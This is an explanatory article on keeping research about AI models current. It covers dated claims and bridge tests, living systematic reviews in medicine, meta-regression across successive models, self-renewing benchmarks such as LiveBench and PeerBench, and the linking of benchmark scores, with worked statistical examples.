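A full record shows which system a study tested, but readers also need to know whether the conclusion applies to other systems. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than just the systems tested, and such claims became more common each year. Some of these claims may be justified, because the estimate doesn't distinguish studies of many leading models from studies of one weak model.

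Iacono argues that authors should update individual claims, not whole papers, because some claims date faster than others.

| Type of claim | Example | How fast it is likely to date | What authors should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability | A model names the right diagnosis in 90% of cases | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the test set-up | Date the claim, add a note at acceptance and run a bridge test if the conclusion might change |
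| Deployed behaviour | A chatbot refuses a certain kind of request | Fast, after any change to the product | Report the full configuration and set an update trigger for product changes |
| Error patterns | A model's advice changes when the question is reworded | Varies, since a pattern can persist while scores improve | Retest typical failures and borderline cases |
| Effects on people | Users make no better decisions with a chatbot than without one | Often slower | Record the model and ask whether the effect depends on its abilities |

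The Oxford study contains more than one type of claim. Its scores for the models alone measure ability, and a new model can beat them within months. Its main finding is about effects on people and may last longer, but a model that reliably asked for missing symptoms could overturn it too, so a claim's type only suggests how soon to check it again.

Authors can limit a claim's reach just by wording it carefully. Iacono's template is "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C". Take a timeless claim such as "LLMs do not help people choose the right medical care." A dated version based on the Oxford study would be:

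> Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, people in the UK who used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ chose the right course of action about as often as people who used their usual sources.

The second sentence will still be true in ten years. It also shows readers what they would have to assume to apply the result to a newer chatbot.

Iacono also asks authors to add a short note when a journal accepts their paper, listing relevant releases since they collected the data and the conclusions these might affect. The journal accepted the Oxford study on 22 October 2025, so its note might have read:

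> Since we collected these data, OpenAI has released GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025) and GPT-5 (7 August 2025). Newer models may identify conditions more accurately. We have not tested whether people make better decisions with them.

Such a note takes minutes to write and requires no new experiment. It cannot show whether the conclusion still holds, however.

The scheme is a proposal that nobody has validated. Iacono has not tested whether different reviewers would put the same claim in the same category, whether the categories predict how fast findings change, or whether readers would make better decisions with them. VERSIO-AI is also a draft, open for public comment.

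### How to run a bridge test

Only 3 of Iacono's 40 records clearly included a rerun on a successor, and two of those changed more than the model. Kliem and colleagues added GPT-5 to a study of epilepsy guidelines about three weeks after its release, but they repeated the questions more times for some models than for others. DevBench, a coding benchmark, tested newer models but also changed how the benchmark was built. A bridge test can isolate the effect of the new model only if the questions, grading and number of runs stay the same.

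Suppose a model answered 60% of a large set of medical cases correctly. When a successor comes out, the researchers draw 100 of the original cases at random, following rules they set in advance, and run them on the new model.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| **Old model wrong** | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

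The new model gets 22 cases newly right and 4 newly wrong. The other 74 have the same result as before and do not affect the gain:

gain = (22 − 4) / 100 = 18 percentage points

The 100 cases are only a sample, so the gain on the full set could be larger or smaller. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

standard error = √[(22 + 4) − (22 − 4)² / 100] / 100 ≈ 4.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from about 9 to 27 points. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due only to which cases the researchers happened to draw. Testing both models on the same cases makes the estimate more precise. If each model had been tested on a separate random sample of 100 cases and received the same score, the interval would be about 5 to 31 points.

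A higher score does not necessarily change the conclusion. If the original authors had argued that a model needs 90% accuracy to work unsupervised, the new model's 78% would still fall short, even with an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. If they had required only 70%, the conclusion would probably have to change.

Rerunning only the cases that the old model got wrong saves money but misses new errors. In this example, researchers would see that the new model fixed 22 of 40 failures, but not that it made 4 new errors. Because every rerun case starts out wrong, the result can only stay the same or improve. If a worse successor got 10 cases newly right and 20 newly wrong, its accuracy would drop by 10 points, yet a rerun of the failures would show 10 successes and no losses.

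Even an unchanged model would seem to improve, because answers vary between runs and some failures would become successes by luck. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from Chen and colleagues, who put the same questions to the same version twice. If the old snapshot is still available, researchers can measure this variation by rerunning it on the same 100 cases at the same time as the new one. The rerun also reveals any change in how the provider serves the old snapshot.

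Iacono recommends a different kind of sample, with cases chosen because they could change the conclusion, such as borderline, difficult or safety-critical ones. These cases are useful for checking whether a dangerous error persists, but they cannot show how much average performance has changed. Researchers also cannot reliably predict which cases a new model will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal warning sign. A sensible plan is to test a random sample to measure average performance, test a separate set of critical cases, and report the two results separately.

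One hundred cases are enough to detect a gain of 18 points, but many updates have smaller effects. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases in four families of open models on a fixed set of 200 trustworthiness questions, and scores moved by an average of 6 to 9 points. If 13 of 100 cases went from wrong to right and 6 went from right to wrong, the gain would be 7 points, with an interval from about −1 to 15, so it would still be possible that nothing had changed. With 400 cases and the same proportions, the interval would be about 3 to 11 points.

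Bridge tests are harder for findings about people. People cannot repeat a scenario as if they had never seen it, so the test needs new participants and loses the precision gained from reusing the same cases. With 100 responses per group instead of the Oxford study's 600, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. A small bridge test could therefore detect a large improvement in people's decisions but would probably miss a modest one.

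## How living systematic reviews work in medicine, and how many stay up to date

A living systematic review updates the answer to a whole question, rather than a single study as a bridge test does. Medical researchers have produced these reviews for about a decade, but many publish one version and never update it, despite promising to do so.

In *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), Elliott, Turner and colleagues proposed the format because conventional reviews were often out of date when they appeared. Authors commonly published more than a year after their last search for studies. In neurotrauma research, the median wait between a study's publication and its inclusion in a published review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years, depending on study type or topic. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews that had not been updated lacked evidence that would have substantively changed their conclusions.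 Elliott and colleagues suggested replacing occasional large rewrites with moderate, continuous work on one online document.

### From protocol to retirement

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, issued guidance on living reviews in 2019. *Methods and guidance on conducting, reporting, publishing, and appraising living systematic reviews* (Iannizzi, Akl and colleagues, 2023) summarised it along with 20 other papers. Under Cochrane's guidance, a question suits the format if it matters to decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to appear.

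Cochrane's review of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking met these conditions and became a living review in 2020. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, describe how they ran it.

A systematic review begins with a protocol, a public plan that sets out the question, the kinds of study that count and the methods. For a living review, the protocol also states how often searches will run, what will trigger an update and when the review will stop being living. The e-cigarette team published these rules before the first monthly search.

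At the start of each month, the team searches four research databases. Automated searches of three of them return only the records added since the previous month. An information specialist regularly revises the search terms to catch studies that use newer words, such as "vapes" and "pods".

Within a week, two people independently screen the results, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full papers. To avoid counting the same participants twice, they record whether each relevant paper reports a new study, an ongoing study or more results from a study they already have.

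Two authors then independently extract the data from each new study and assess its risk of bias. They do this every month, even if they don't expect to publish an update soon, so the data are ready when they need them. Next, they decide what to do with the month's findings.

| Result of the monthly search | Tell readers | Extract data | Start a full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Yes | No | No |
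| New evidence that does not affect the conclusions | Yes | Yes | No |
| New evidence with an important effect on the conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A change in what a result means, or in how certain it is, can count as an important effect. Cochrane authors use a system called GRADE to rate certainty from "very low" to "high", and they lower the rating for problems such as biased studies, imprecise results or evidence that doesn't quite match the question. A study of a new group of people or a new type of device can also trigger an update. For example, the first trial in pregnancy was a reason to consider one.

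The team aims to publish a full update within three months of the search that triggered it. New evidence can arrive during those months, so Butler and colleagues set stopping rules. They halt an update only for evidence that changes the certainty or direction of the main result on quitting, or that affects the findings on serious harm in specified ways. With looser rules, a team in a busy field might keep halting its updates and never publish.

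Elliott and colleagues proposed that the more an update changes a review, the more closely it should be checked. If a search finds no new studies, the review team only changes the search date. If new studies barely affect the results, an editor can check the update. Outside reviewers are needed only when the results or conclusions change substantially. Living reviews also need suitable statistical methods, because repeating an ordinary significance test at each update produces extra false positives.

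Since November 2024, authors have had a reporting standard for living reviews. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, added four items to the usual checklist for systematic reviews:

- the schedule and triggers for each step, including any plan to retire the review
- changes to the methods since the previous version
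- changes to the results since the previous version
- the authors of each version and what they did

Authors must also state whether they applied any new method to the studies they had already included. Otherwise, a result could change between versions just because the authors judged old and new studies differently. Akl and colleagues illustrated their recommendations with passages from published reviews, but they found no example for this one.

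Between versions, authors should post a dated status notice saying whether the review is still active, when they last searched for studies (if they have done so since the previous version), and which eligible studies they have found but not yet added.

A review can leave living mode when the evidence is conclusive, the question matters less, no more studies are likely or the money runs out. Butler and colleagues mention a review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions. Its reviewers began monthly searches in May 2017 and stopped in August 2022 because they considered the evidence reasonably certain.

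Other teams just stop publishing updates. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* (Khamis, Kahale and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets a limit of three times the planned update interval for its survey of living reviews. A review due every three months would lose its living status after nine months without an update.

### How many reviews are updated

The survey found 76 living reviews published up to April 2021. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* (Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues, 2022) divided the reviews' 279 publications by type.

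| Type of publication | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 31 | 11% |
| First version | 64 | 23% |
| Partial update, which relies on an earlier version for the rest | 138 | 50% |
| Full update | 46 | 16% |

The reviews had a median of two publications each. Protocols count as publications, so a review with two may consist of a plan and a first version, with no updates. But many of these reviews were new, since about 63% concerned COVID-19 and were at most about a year old.

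Reviews with a stated schedule also fell behind. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) report in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* that 42% had gone more than three times their planned interval without a new version, though this figure is based on only 19 reviews. None of the 76 reviews surveyed carried a retirement notice, so readers could not tell an abandoned review from a late one. In a later update of the survey, which covered 168 living reviews, the timing of updates again varied widely.

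De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, 8 had been updated once and 4 more than once. Two had first appeared that year, so not every missing update was overdue. But 20 were still labelled as living, and 7 of those had gone more than a year without a new version.

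Cochrane did better than most at updating its living reviews. De Silva and colleagues cite one study in which 38% of 213 living reviews on all topics had been updated, and another of 64 COVID-19 reviews in which the share updated was about half of Cochrane's.

| Interval in Cochrane's COVID-19 living reviews | Median |
|---|---|
| From search to publication | 152 days |
| From one search to the next | 199 days |
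| From one version to the next, in reviews with updates | 410 days |

De Silva and colleagues compared 16 of the reviews with a list of randomised trials kept for Australia's living COVID-19 guidelines to find what the reviews were missing. Of the 241 relevant trials, the reviews had included or considered 118 and listed 4 as awaiting assessment, which left 119 missing.

Of the missing trials, 69, with more than 22,000 participants, came out after the latest version of the relevant review. Another 49, with over 14,000 participants, came out between the review's submission and its publication. The remaining trial appeared in a small preprint posted before the review's search.

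De Silva and colleagues did not redo the analyses, so it is unclear how many conclusions these trials would have changed. The review authors they interviewed generally believed their conclusions still held. Readers had to trust this judgment, because only 1 of the 20 reviews still in living mode showed the evidence found since publication. Among the 12 reviews with updates, 6 reported changed conclusions, 2 reported no change and 4 did not report either. The proportion may differ in the other reviews, since authors often update a review because its conclusions have changed.

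### Why the updates stopped

De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews. Several blamed slow editing. "By the time it gets published, it's out of date again," one said. The publication dates support this complaint. Of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 for which dates were available, Cochrane published 18 within three months, but it published none of the 13 submitted later that quickly. The authors attributed much of the change to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial process.

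Review teams also had less time and money as the pandemic went on. They had put other work aside early on, but clinicians then returned to their normal duties and funding ended. Some teams kept going with money from their own institutions, and the review became one of many research tasks. Others retired their reviews.

Screening became harder as weak studies accumulated, especially in reviews of diagnostic tests. One team gave up because the new studies repeated the old ones without improving the answer. In an early trial of living reviews that Natarajan and colleagues describe, teams screened between 3 and 300 records a month, and each author spent between five minutes and 32 hours on the work. A living review of all medical uses of LLMs would start near the 300-record end of that range, since a PubMed search by Bin Tareaf and colleagues found an average of about 277 records on LLMs a month.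 A review of a narrower question would be easier to maintain.

Written rules for when to update did not solve these problems. Six of Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews were supposed to be updated every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule. Such rules make missed updates obvious, but authors still need the time and money to produce them.

### Reviews that kept going

Some teams did keep their reviews up to date. The Pan American Health Organization began a living review of COVID-19 treatments in April 2020 with 44 studies of 18 treatments. After 48 updates, it covered 924 randomised trials of 305 treatments, according to Natarajan and colleagues.

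Australia's living COVID-19 guidelines were updated weekly. Guideline authors can revise a single recommendation when new evidence arrives, without rewriting the whole document. The guideline team's list of trials, sorted by treatment, was complete enough for De Silva and colleagues to use as their standard. They were involved in the guidelines, and two of them had helped develop Cochrane's guidance on living reviews, so they had little reason to exaggerate the format's failures.

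The e-cigarette team published three full updates in two years. By comparison, Cochrane authors had historically updated an ordinary review every three or four years. The team had several things that many of the COVID-19 authors lacked:

- a grant from the charity Cancer Research UK that covered the living review
- a core group of three researchers who met every week
- an agreed process with the editors, whom the team alerted as soon as it triggered an update
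- a web page and podcast where it could report new studies each month without waiting for a full update

It's impossible to say which of these mattered most. Butler and colleagues described their own project, and smoking researchers did not face the sudden loss of urgency that COVID-19 researchers did. The evidence is strongest for the editorial process, because delays at Cochrane rose sharply within the same group of reviews.

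### What automation can do

Several of the COVID-19 authors hoped software would take over the repetitive work. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 studies that used or developed such software for living reviews, and found 34 tools, some of which could help with more than one stage of a review.

| Stage of the review | Tools |
|---|---|
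| Searching and screening | 18 |
| Extracting data and assessing bias | 20 |
| Combining and analysing results | 10 |
| Publishing the update | 1 |

RobotReviewer LIVE, which covers every stage, was the only tool for publishing updates. Automation has therefore done little to reduce the editorial delays that the Cochrane authors complained about.

A screening tool's recall is the share of relevant studies that it finds, and its precision is the share of the studies it selects that are relevant. If 50 of 1,000 records are relevant and the tool selects 100, including 48 of the relevant ones, its recall is 96% and its precision is 48%. When precision is low, the authors spend time on irrelevant records, but low recall is worse because they may never see the studies that the tool missed.

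Recall averaged 96.24% in the nine studies that reported it, and precision ranged from 0.2% to 100% in the eight studies that reported it. A tool with very low precision can still help if it removes enough irrelevant records. For example, Chou and colleagues reported 100% recall and only 0.2% to 8% precision, yet estimated savings of 2 to 13.2 hours.

LLMs can also extract data. Natarajan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus independently extracted data from the same studies. The two models agreed on 87% of items, and their shared answers were 94% accurate. When they disagreed, each model criticised the other's answer, which raised accuracy on those items from 40–50% to 76%. A team could therefore accept most of the matching answers after light checks and have people examine the rest. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide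 to what LLMs can do now.

Song and colleagues' paper is itself a living review. They searched up to 2 April 2025 and planned to update it for a year. The first version appeared in the journal in 2026, about nine months into that year. In July 2026, three months after the planned final update, Natarajan and colleagues still cited version 1, which suggests but does not prove that no second version had been published.

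*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Elmore, McGuinness and colleagues, 2025), a living review of methods for automating data extraction, reached its third version in April 2025. A living review of AI tools can therefore last for several versions, though two examples are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Why results for different models cannot simply be averaged

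The average recall of 96.24% combines results for a classifier tested in 2020 and a pair of LLMs released years later, so it doesn't describe any particular tool. Any review that combines studies of successive AI models has this problem.

A meta-analysis works best when the studies test the same thing. Because a drug does not change, each new trial usually makes the estimate more precise. But Natarajan and colleagues note that the effectiveness of COVID-19 antibody treatments changed as the virus evolved, even though the treatments stayed the same.

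E-cigarettes are a closer parallel to AI because manufacturers keep changing them. When Butler and colleagues started their living review, the few available trials had tested outdated devices. The reviewers lowered their certainty rating because the evidence applied only indirectly to newer products, and they treated trials of newer devices as a possible reason to update the review. Reviewers of AI could likewise lower their certainty rating when the trials tested superseded models.

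A review's delay also adds to the delay of the studies it includes. As reported earlier, the median study comparing LLMs appeared 474 days after the release of its newest model. If a review then took 152 days from search to publication, as Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews typically did, that model would be about 626 days old when the review appeared, even if the study was published on the day of the search. This is only a rough estimate because the two medians come from different fields.

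Suppose three equally large trials measure how much a chatbot improves people's medical decisions compared with a control group. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Release date | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | −2 percentage points |
| B | January 2025 | +4 percentage points |
| C | January 2026 | +10 percentage points |

The average effect is +4 points, which matches model B but is wrong for the other two. If researchers publish three more trials of model A, each with the same result as before, the average falls to +1 point, although none of the chatbots has become worse. The new trials also make the average look more precise. This could easily happen, because many researchers keep testing old models.

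Meta-regression avoids this by estimating how the effect changes with features of the studies, such as the model's release date. A suitable equation is:

yᵢⱼ = α + βtⱼ + γxᵢ + mⱼ + sᵢ + eᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢⱼ | The effect that study i found for model j |
| α | The expected effect for a model released on a chosen starting date, when xᵢ is 0 |
| βtⱼ | The change per year (β) times the years from the starting date to the model's release (tⱼ) |
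| γxᵢ | The difference made by a feature of the study, such as whether it used real or simulated patients |
| mⱼ | How much better or worse model j is than expected for its release date |
| sᵢ | How much study i's results differ from those of similar studies, whichever model it tests |
| eᵢⱼ | Random error from the limited size of the study |

In the invented example, with January 2024 as the starting date and no differences in study design, α is −2 and β is +6 points a year. Adding three more trials of model A does not change this line. A real analysis would need far more than three trials to estimate the other terms.

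With enough data, the regression can estimate how quickly the effect is changing, how much models of the same age differ, and how much results vary between studies of the same model. To separate the last two, some studies must test several models, and some models must appear in several studies. If every team tested one model that nobody else used, readers couldn't tell whether a good result came from a good model or an easy test. A bridge test that runs the old and new models side by side provides some of this overlap.

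The model term has to be a random deviation from the trend. Each model has only one release date, so if reviewers gave every model its own coefficient, those coefficients would account for the whole trend and reviewers could not estimate the effect of release date.

Even a well-estimated trend does not show that better models caused the improvement. Later studies may have used better prompts or easier cases, and their control groups may have had AI answers in their search results. Comparisons of two models within the same study are more reliable.

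Predictions for untested models are even less certain. The line in the example gives +16 points for a model released in January 2027. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points between models of the same age and 4 points between studies. The combined standard deviation is:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 points

About 95% of results would then fall within 1.96 × 5, or roughly 10 points, of the prediction. A large new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from +6 to +26 points, even if reviewers know the trend exactly and it continues. The trend also can't stay linear indefinitely, because no one can make more than 100% of decisions correctly. Reviewers can use the regression to choose which new model to test first, but they still need to test it.

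The rules for updating and retiring a review would also need to change. A new model's release provides no evidence about its effects until someone studies it, so the release should prompt a search for new studies or a bridge test, and reviewers should use the results to decide whether to publish a new version. Reviewers could retire a review of a single model once its developer withdraws it. For a broader question, such as whether chatbots improve people's medical decisions, conclusive evidence about today's models would be a weak reason to stop updating the review, because people will soon be using different ones.

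## Benchmarks that replace their own questions

Many of the studies in a living review use benchmarks, and a benchmark can go out of date even if someone tests every new model on it. Its questions can leak into training data (contamination), or the best models can score too closely for it to show which is better (saturation). Living benchmarks replace their questions to deal with both problems, but researchers then need a way to compare scores from different versions.

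### Contamination and saturation

Some of the clearest evidence of contamination comes from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) cites research in which models did much worse on problems published after their training data ended. On earlier problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. Even partial memorisation can distort a score. A model that can solve half the questions in a set and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the set will score about 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5).

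To measure saturation, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 benchmarks. They divided the difference by its standard error and turned the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 89%. This method gives a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, so R is 0.41 and the index is 0.85. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

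That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root, which treats a 1,000-question benchmark as if it had only 32. Using all 1,000 questions, the standard error in the example would be 1.3 points and the index would fall to 0.005, in the lowest of their five bands. The number of questions also enters the formula directly, which partly explains their finding that larger benchmarks were less saturated.

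Keeping questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation. The 8 benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as the 52 public ones, although 8 is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Secrecy can stop models from memorising answers, but models can still improve until they answer nearly everything correctly. New questions therefore also have to be harder than the ones they replace.

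### One round of renewal

LiveBench, which White and colleagues launched in 2024, is a benchmark that replaces its own questions. It had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions.

The team starts by collecting new material, such as recent competition problems, news articles and datasets. Some tasks are easy to renew with software. In one task, a program adds common misspellings to the abstracts of new research papers, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. In another, a program shuffles the sentences of a new film's plot summary. Other questions take more work, including 50 on spatial reasoning that the team wrote by hand.

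The next step is **checking the questions**. LiveBench uses only questions with an objectively correct answer, so software can grade them, and aims for tasks on which the top models succeed 30–70% of the time. New questions can also accidentally reveal their answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer and left the timestamps unchanged, so entrants could work out the answers from them.

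Choosing questions because current models fail them can make later models' progress look larger than it is. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, included only questions that five models had got wrong. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of all possible questions, but not the same half. If the organisers keep only questions that the first model fails and the second solves, the second will look far better. A later model has the same kind of advantage over the five used to filter the questions.

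**Running the models** has to be cheap enough to repeat. The LiveBench team planned to keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and test each on about 200 questions a month, for a total of up to about 10,000 answers. To stay within the 50-model limit, they keep only about two versions from each model family.

The team then waits a month before releasing the questions, so about a sixth of the benchmark is private at any time. This keeps the newest questions off the public internet, but developers of commercial models still receive them during testing. Sculley and colleagues therefore recommend treating a question as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model over the internet.

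Finally, the team retires questions, starting with the oldest tasks and those easiest for current models. Each update is supposed to replace about a sixth of the questions, which would renew the whole benchmark in roughly six months.

White and colleagues reported that the rankings hardly changed over their first two updates, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions (1 would mean an identical order). Average scores of models tested in every version fell by about 1.2%, which suggests that the questions became slightly harder. But the second update replaced only 132 of the 1,000 questions, so most of the agreement in rankings comes from questions that both versions shared. A stronger check would rank the models on the new questions alone.

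### Other ways to find unseen questions

LiveCodeBench, which supplies some of LiveBench's coding questions, labels each programming problem with its contest date. Researchers can then test a model only on problems published after its training data ended. This works only while someone keeps adding problems, because a newer model may have trained on everything in an old set. In July 2026, the latest public set was release_v6, according to systems-analysis.ru. *LiveMathematicianBench* applies the same idea to research mathematics, with monthly multiple-choice questions from new papers. According to its leaderboard, it was last updated on 23 March 2026.

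LiveBench and LiveCodeBench had recent enough results for Akhtar and colleagues to include them in their February 2026 study. People were therefore still testing models on them, though the questions may not have been new. Abacus.AI, an AI company, sponsors LiveBench. The LiveBench team planned to run the tests on its own institutions' computers, with some help from volunteers.

**Future events.** ForecastBench asks models for the probabilities of future events, so nobody can leak the answers. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar contest, CAFA 5, in which 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published results. This delay is a drawback because a developer may release a model's successor before the model's score is final. Some periods are also easier to predict than others,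 so a higher score in July than in January need not mean a better model.

**Competitions with new tasks.** In a competition, many teams attempt the same new problems at the same time, so nobody can study them first. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, a coding contest, left submitted models unchanged for three months, then tested them on software problems that people had reported during that time.

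Sculley and colleagues favour competitions because they think preventing leaks matters more than letting others repeat the exact test later. They worked at Kaggle, a Google-owned competition platform, so they had an interest in this conclusion. Kaggle can run entries on isolated machines with no internet connection, which protects the questions well. But a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers cannot enter such a contest, and a model released after the deadline cannot compete on equal terms once the problems are public.

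**Sealed question banks.** Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, in which independent testers write private questions for monthly rounds. Before running any models, each tester publishes a hash of the questions, which is a short code computed from their text. Changing the text changes the code, so testers cannot secretly replace questions after seeing the results. They also publish hashes of the models' answers.

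A public random-number source then selects some questions for the testers to reveal, and other testers rerun them to check the reported scores. At the end of the round, the testers publish all the questions and never use them again. A hash can't show whether a tester gave the questions to a developer beforehand, so testers also pay a deposit that they can lose for misconduct.

Only models released before the testers start writing questions can take part in a PeerBench round. If rounds run back to back, a model that just misses one could wait almost two months for a score. PeerBench is a prototype, and Wohnig and colleagues leave to future work how to score new models between rounds and how to combine scores. They suggest funding the benchmark with submission fees and public money.

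**Central reruns.** Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub updates the list of models rather than the questions. According to *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch AI's staff run the tests on old and new models themselves, often on the day of a release, which avoids differences between testers' harnesses. They publish each prompt, answer and score, along with the code. Central reruns do not remove contamination, although a CAPTCHA keeps automated programs from copying the published answers into training data. Epoch AI's capability data included a model released in June 2026, so the organisation was still updating its records then.

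### Comparing scores from different question sets

According to Epoch AI, each LiveBench release has fixed tasks and scoring, so scores within a release are comparable. Comparisons between releases are harder, and they matter more when the leading model changes often. Since GPT-4, no model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for much more than three months, which is about half the time LiveBench planned to take to replace all its questions.

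The simplest solution is to test the old models again on the new questions, as the medical benchmark *LiveClin* does in each round. If there are too many models to retest, or developers have withdrawn some of them, researchers can estimate the missing scores using item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

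probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. In this model, the odds equal e^(θ − b), so switching to a harder set of questions divides every AI model's odds by the same number.

Suppose model A scores 60% on January's questions and 50% on July's. Its odds are 60/40 = 1.5 in January and 50/50 = 1 in July, so the July questions reduced its odds by a factor of 1.5. Model B takes only the July test and scores 60%, which gives odds of 1.5. On January's easier questions, its odds would have been:

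1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

These odds correspond to a score of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. Adding A's 10-point difference to B's score would give a similar answer, 70%, but this method fails near the top of the scale. If B had scored 95% in July, adding 10 points would predict an impossible 105% in January, while the Rasch model would predict about 97%.

The calculation assumes that:

- the questions within each set are equally difficult
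- July's questions are harder by the same factor for both models
- A is the same snapshot in both tests, with the same configuration
- neither model has seen the questions
- neither model gains much by guessing, which could matter in a multiple-choice test

Some violations can change the result substantially. The next table shows what B would really have scored in January, with the three observed scores unchanged.

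| What went wrong | B's real January score | Error in the 69% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A had memorised a fifth of January's questions, and the two sets were equally hard | 60% | 9 points too high |
| A's developer improved it before July, when the original would have scored 40% | 77% | 8 points too low |
| Half the questions in each set were much easier than the other half | 72% | 3 points too low |

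In the first row, A would have scored 50% in January without memorisation, so July's questions only seem harder. In the second, A has improved, so July's questions seem easier than they are. The last row assumes that easy and hard questions are 4 units apart on the difficulty scale. Researchers can avoid the error in that row by estimating each question's difficulty separately, but this requires results from many models.

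The estimate is also less precise than a direct test. With 200 questions in each set, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 79%. If B could take the January test, the interval would be about 63% to 76%. Ten linking models like A would narrow the interval for the estimate to about 62% to 75%. They would also help reveal mistakes, because July's questions should change every model's odds by roughly the same factor. If one model's odds change by a very different factor, it may have seen some of the questions or changed between tests.

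Researchers can link versions through shared questions instead of shared models. This lets them compare new models with ones that are no longer available. However, newer models are most likely to have seen the questions that stay in the benchmark longest. PeerBench never reuses a question, so its rounds would have to share models. With either method, a long chain of links is less reliable than a single link because each link adds error.

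### When a revision changes past scores

Old results may also need revising because of errors in the analysis. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, corrected a statistical mistake in its widely cited measurements of AI progress. The models and their answers had not changed, but the correction lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would need, not how long the model takes. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) gives the formula:

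probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

This closely resembles the Rasch model. The logarithm of the horizon h replaces ability, and the logarithm of the human time t replaces difficulty. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each model.

The mistake was in the part of the calculation that penalised steep slopes, and it made the curves too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March.

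The remaining method can still produce odd results. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its results were strictly better, but without those unexpected failures the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR also tried using one slope for all models, as in the Rasch model, and this predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation better than the other methods it compared.

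The choice of tasks mattered more than the correction. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Almost all of the difference came from a few public tasks about optimising AI systems, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at. Contamination could also produce such a gap, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. More generally, METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, mainly because the estimate depends so much on which tasks are included.

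The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

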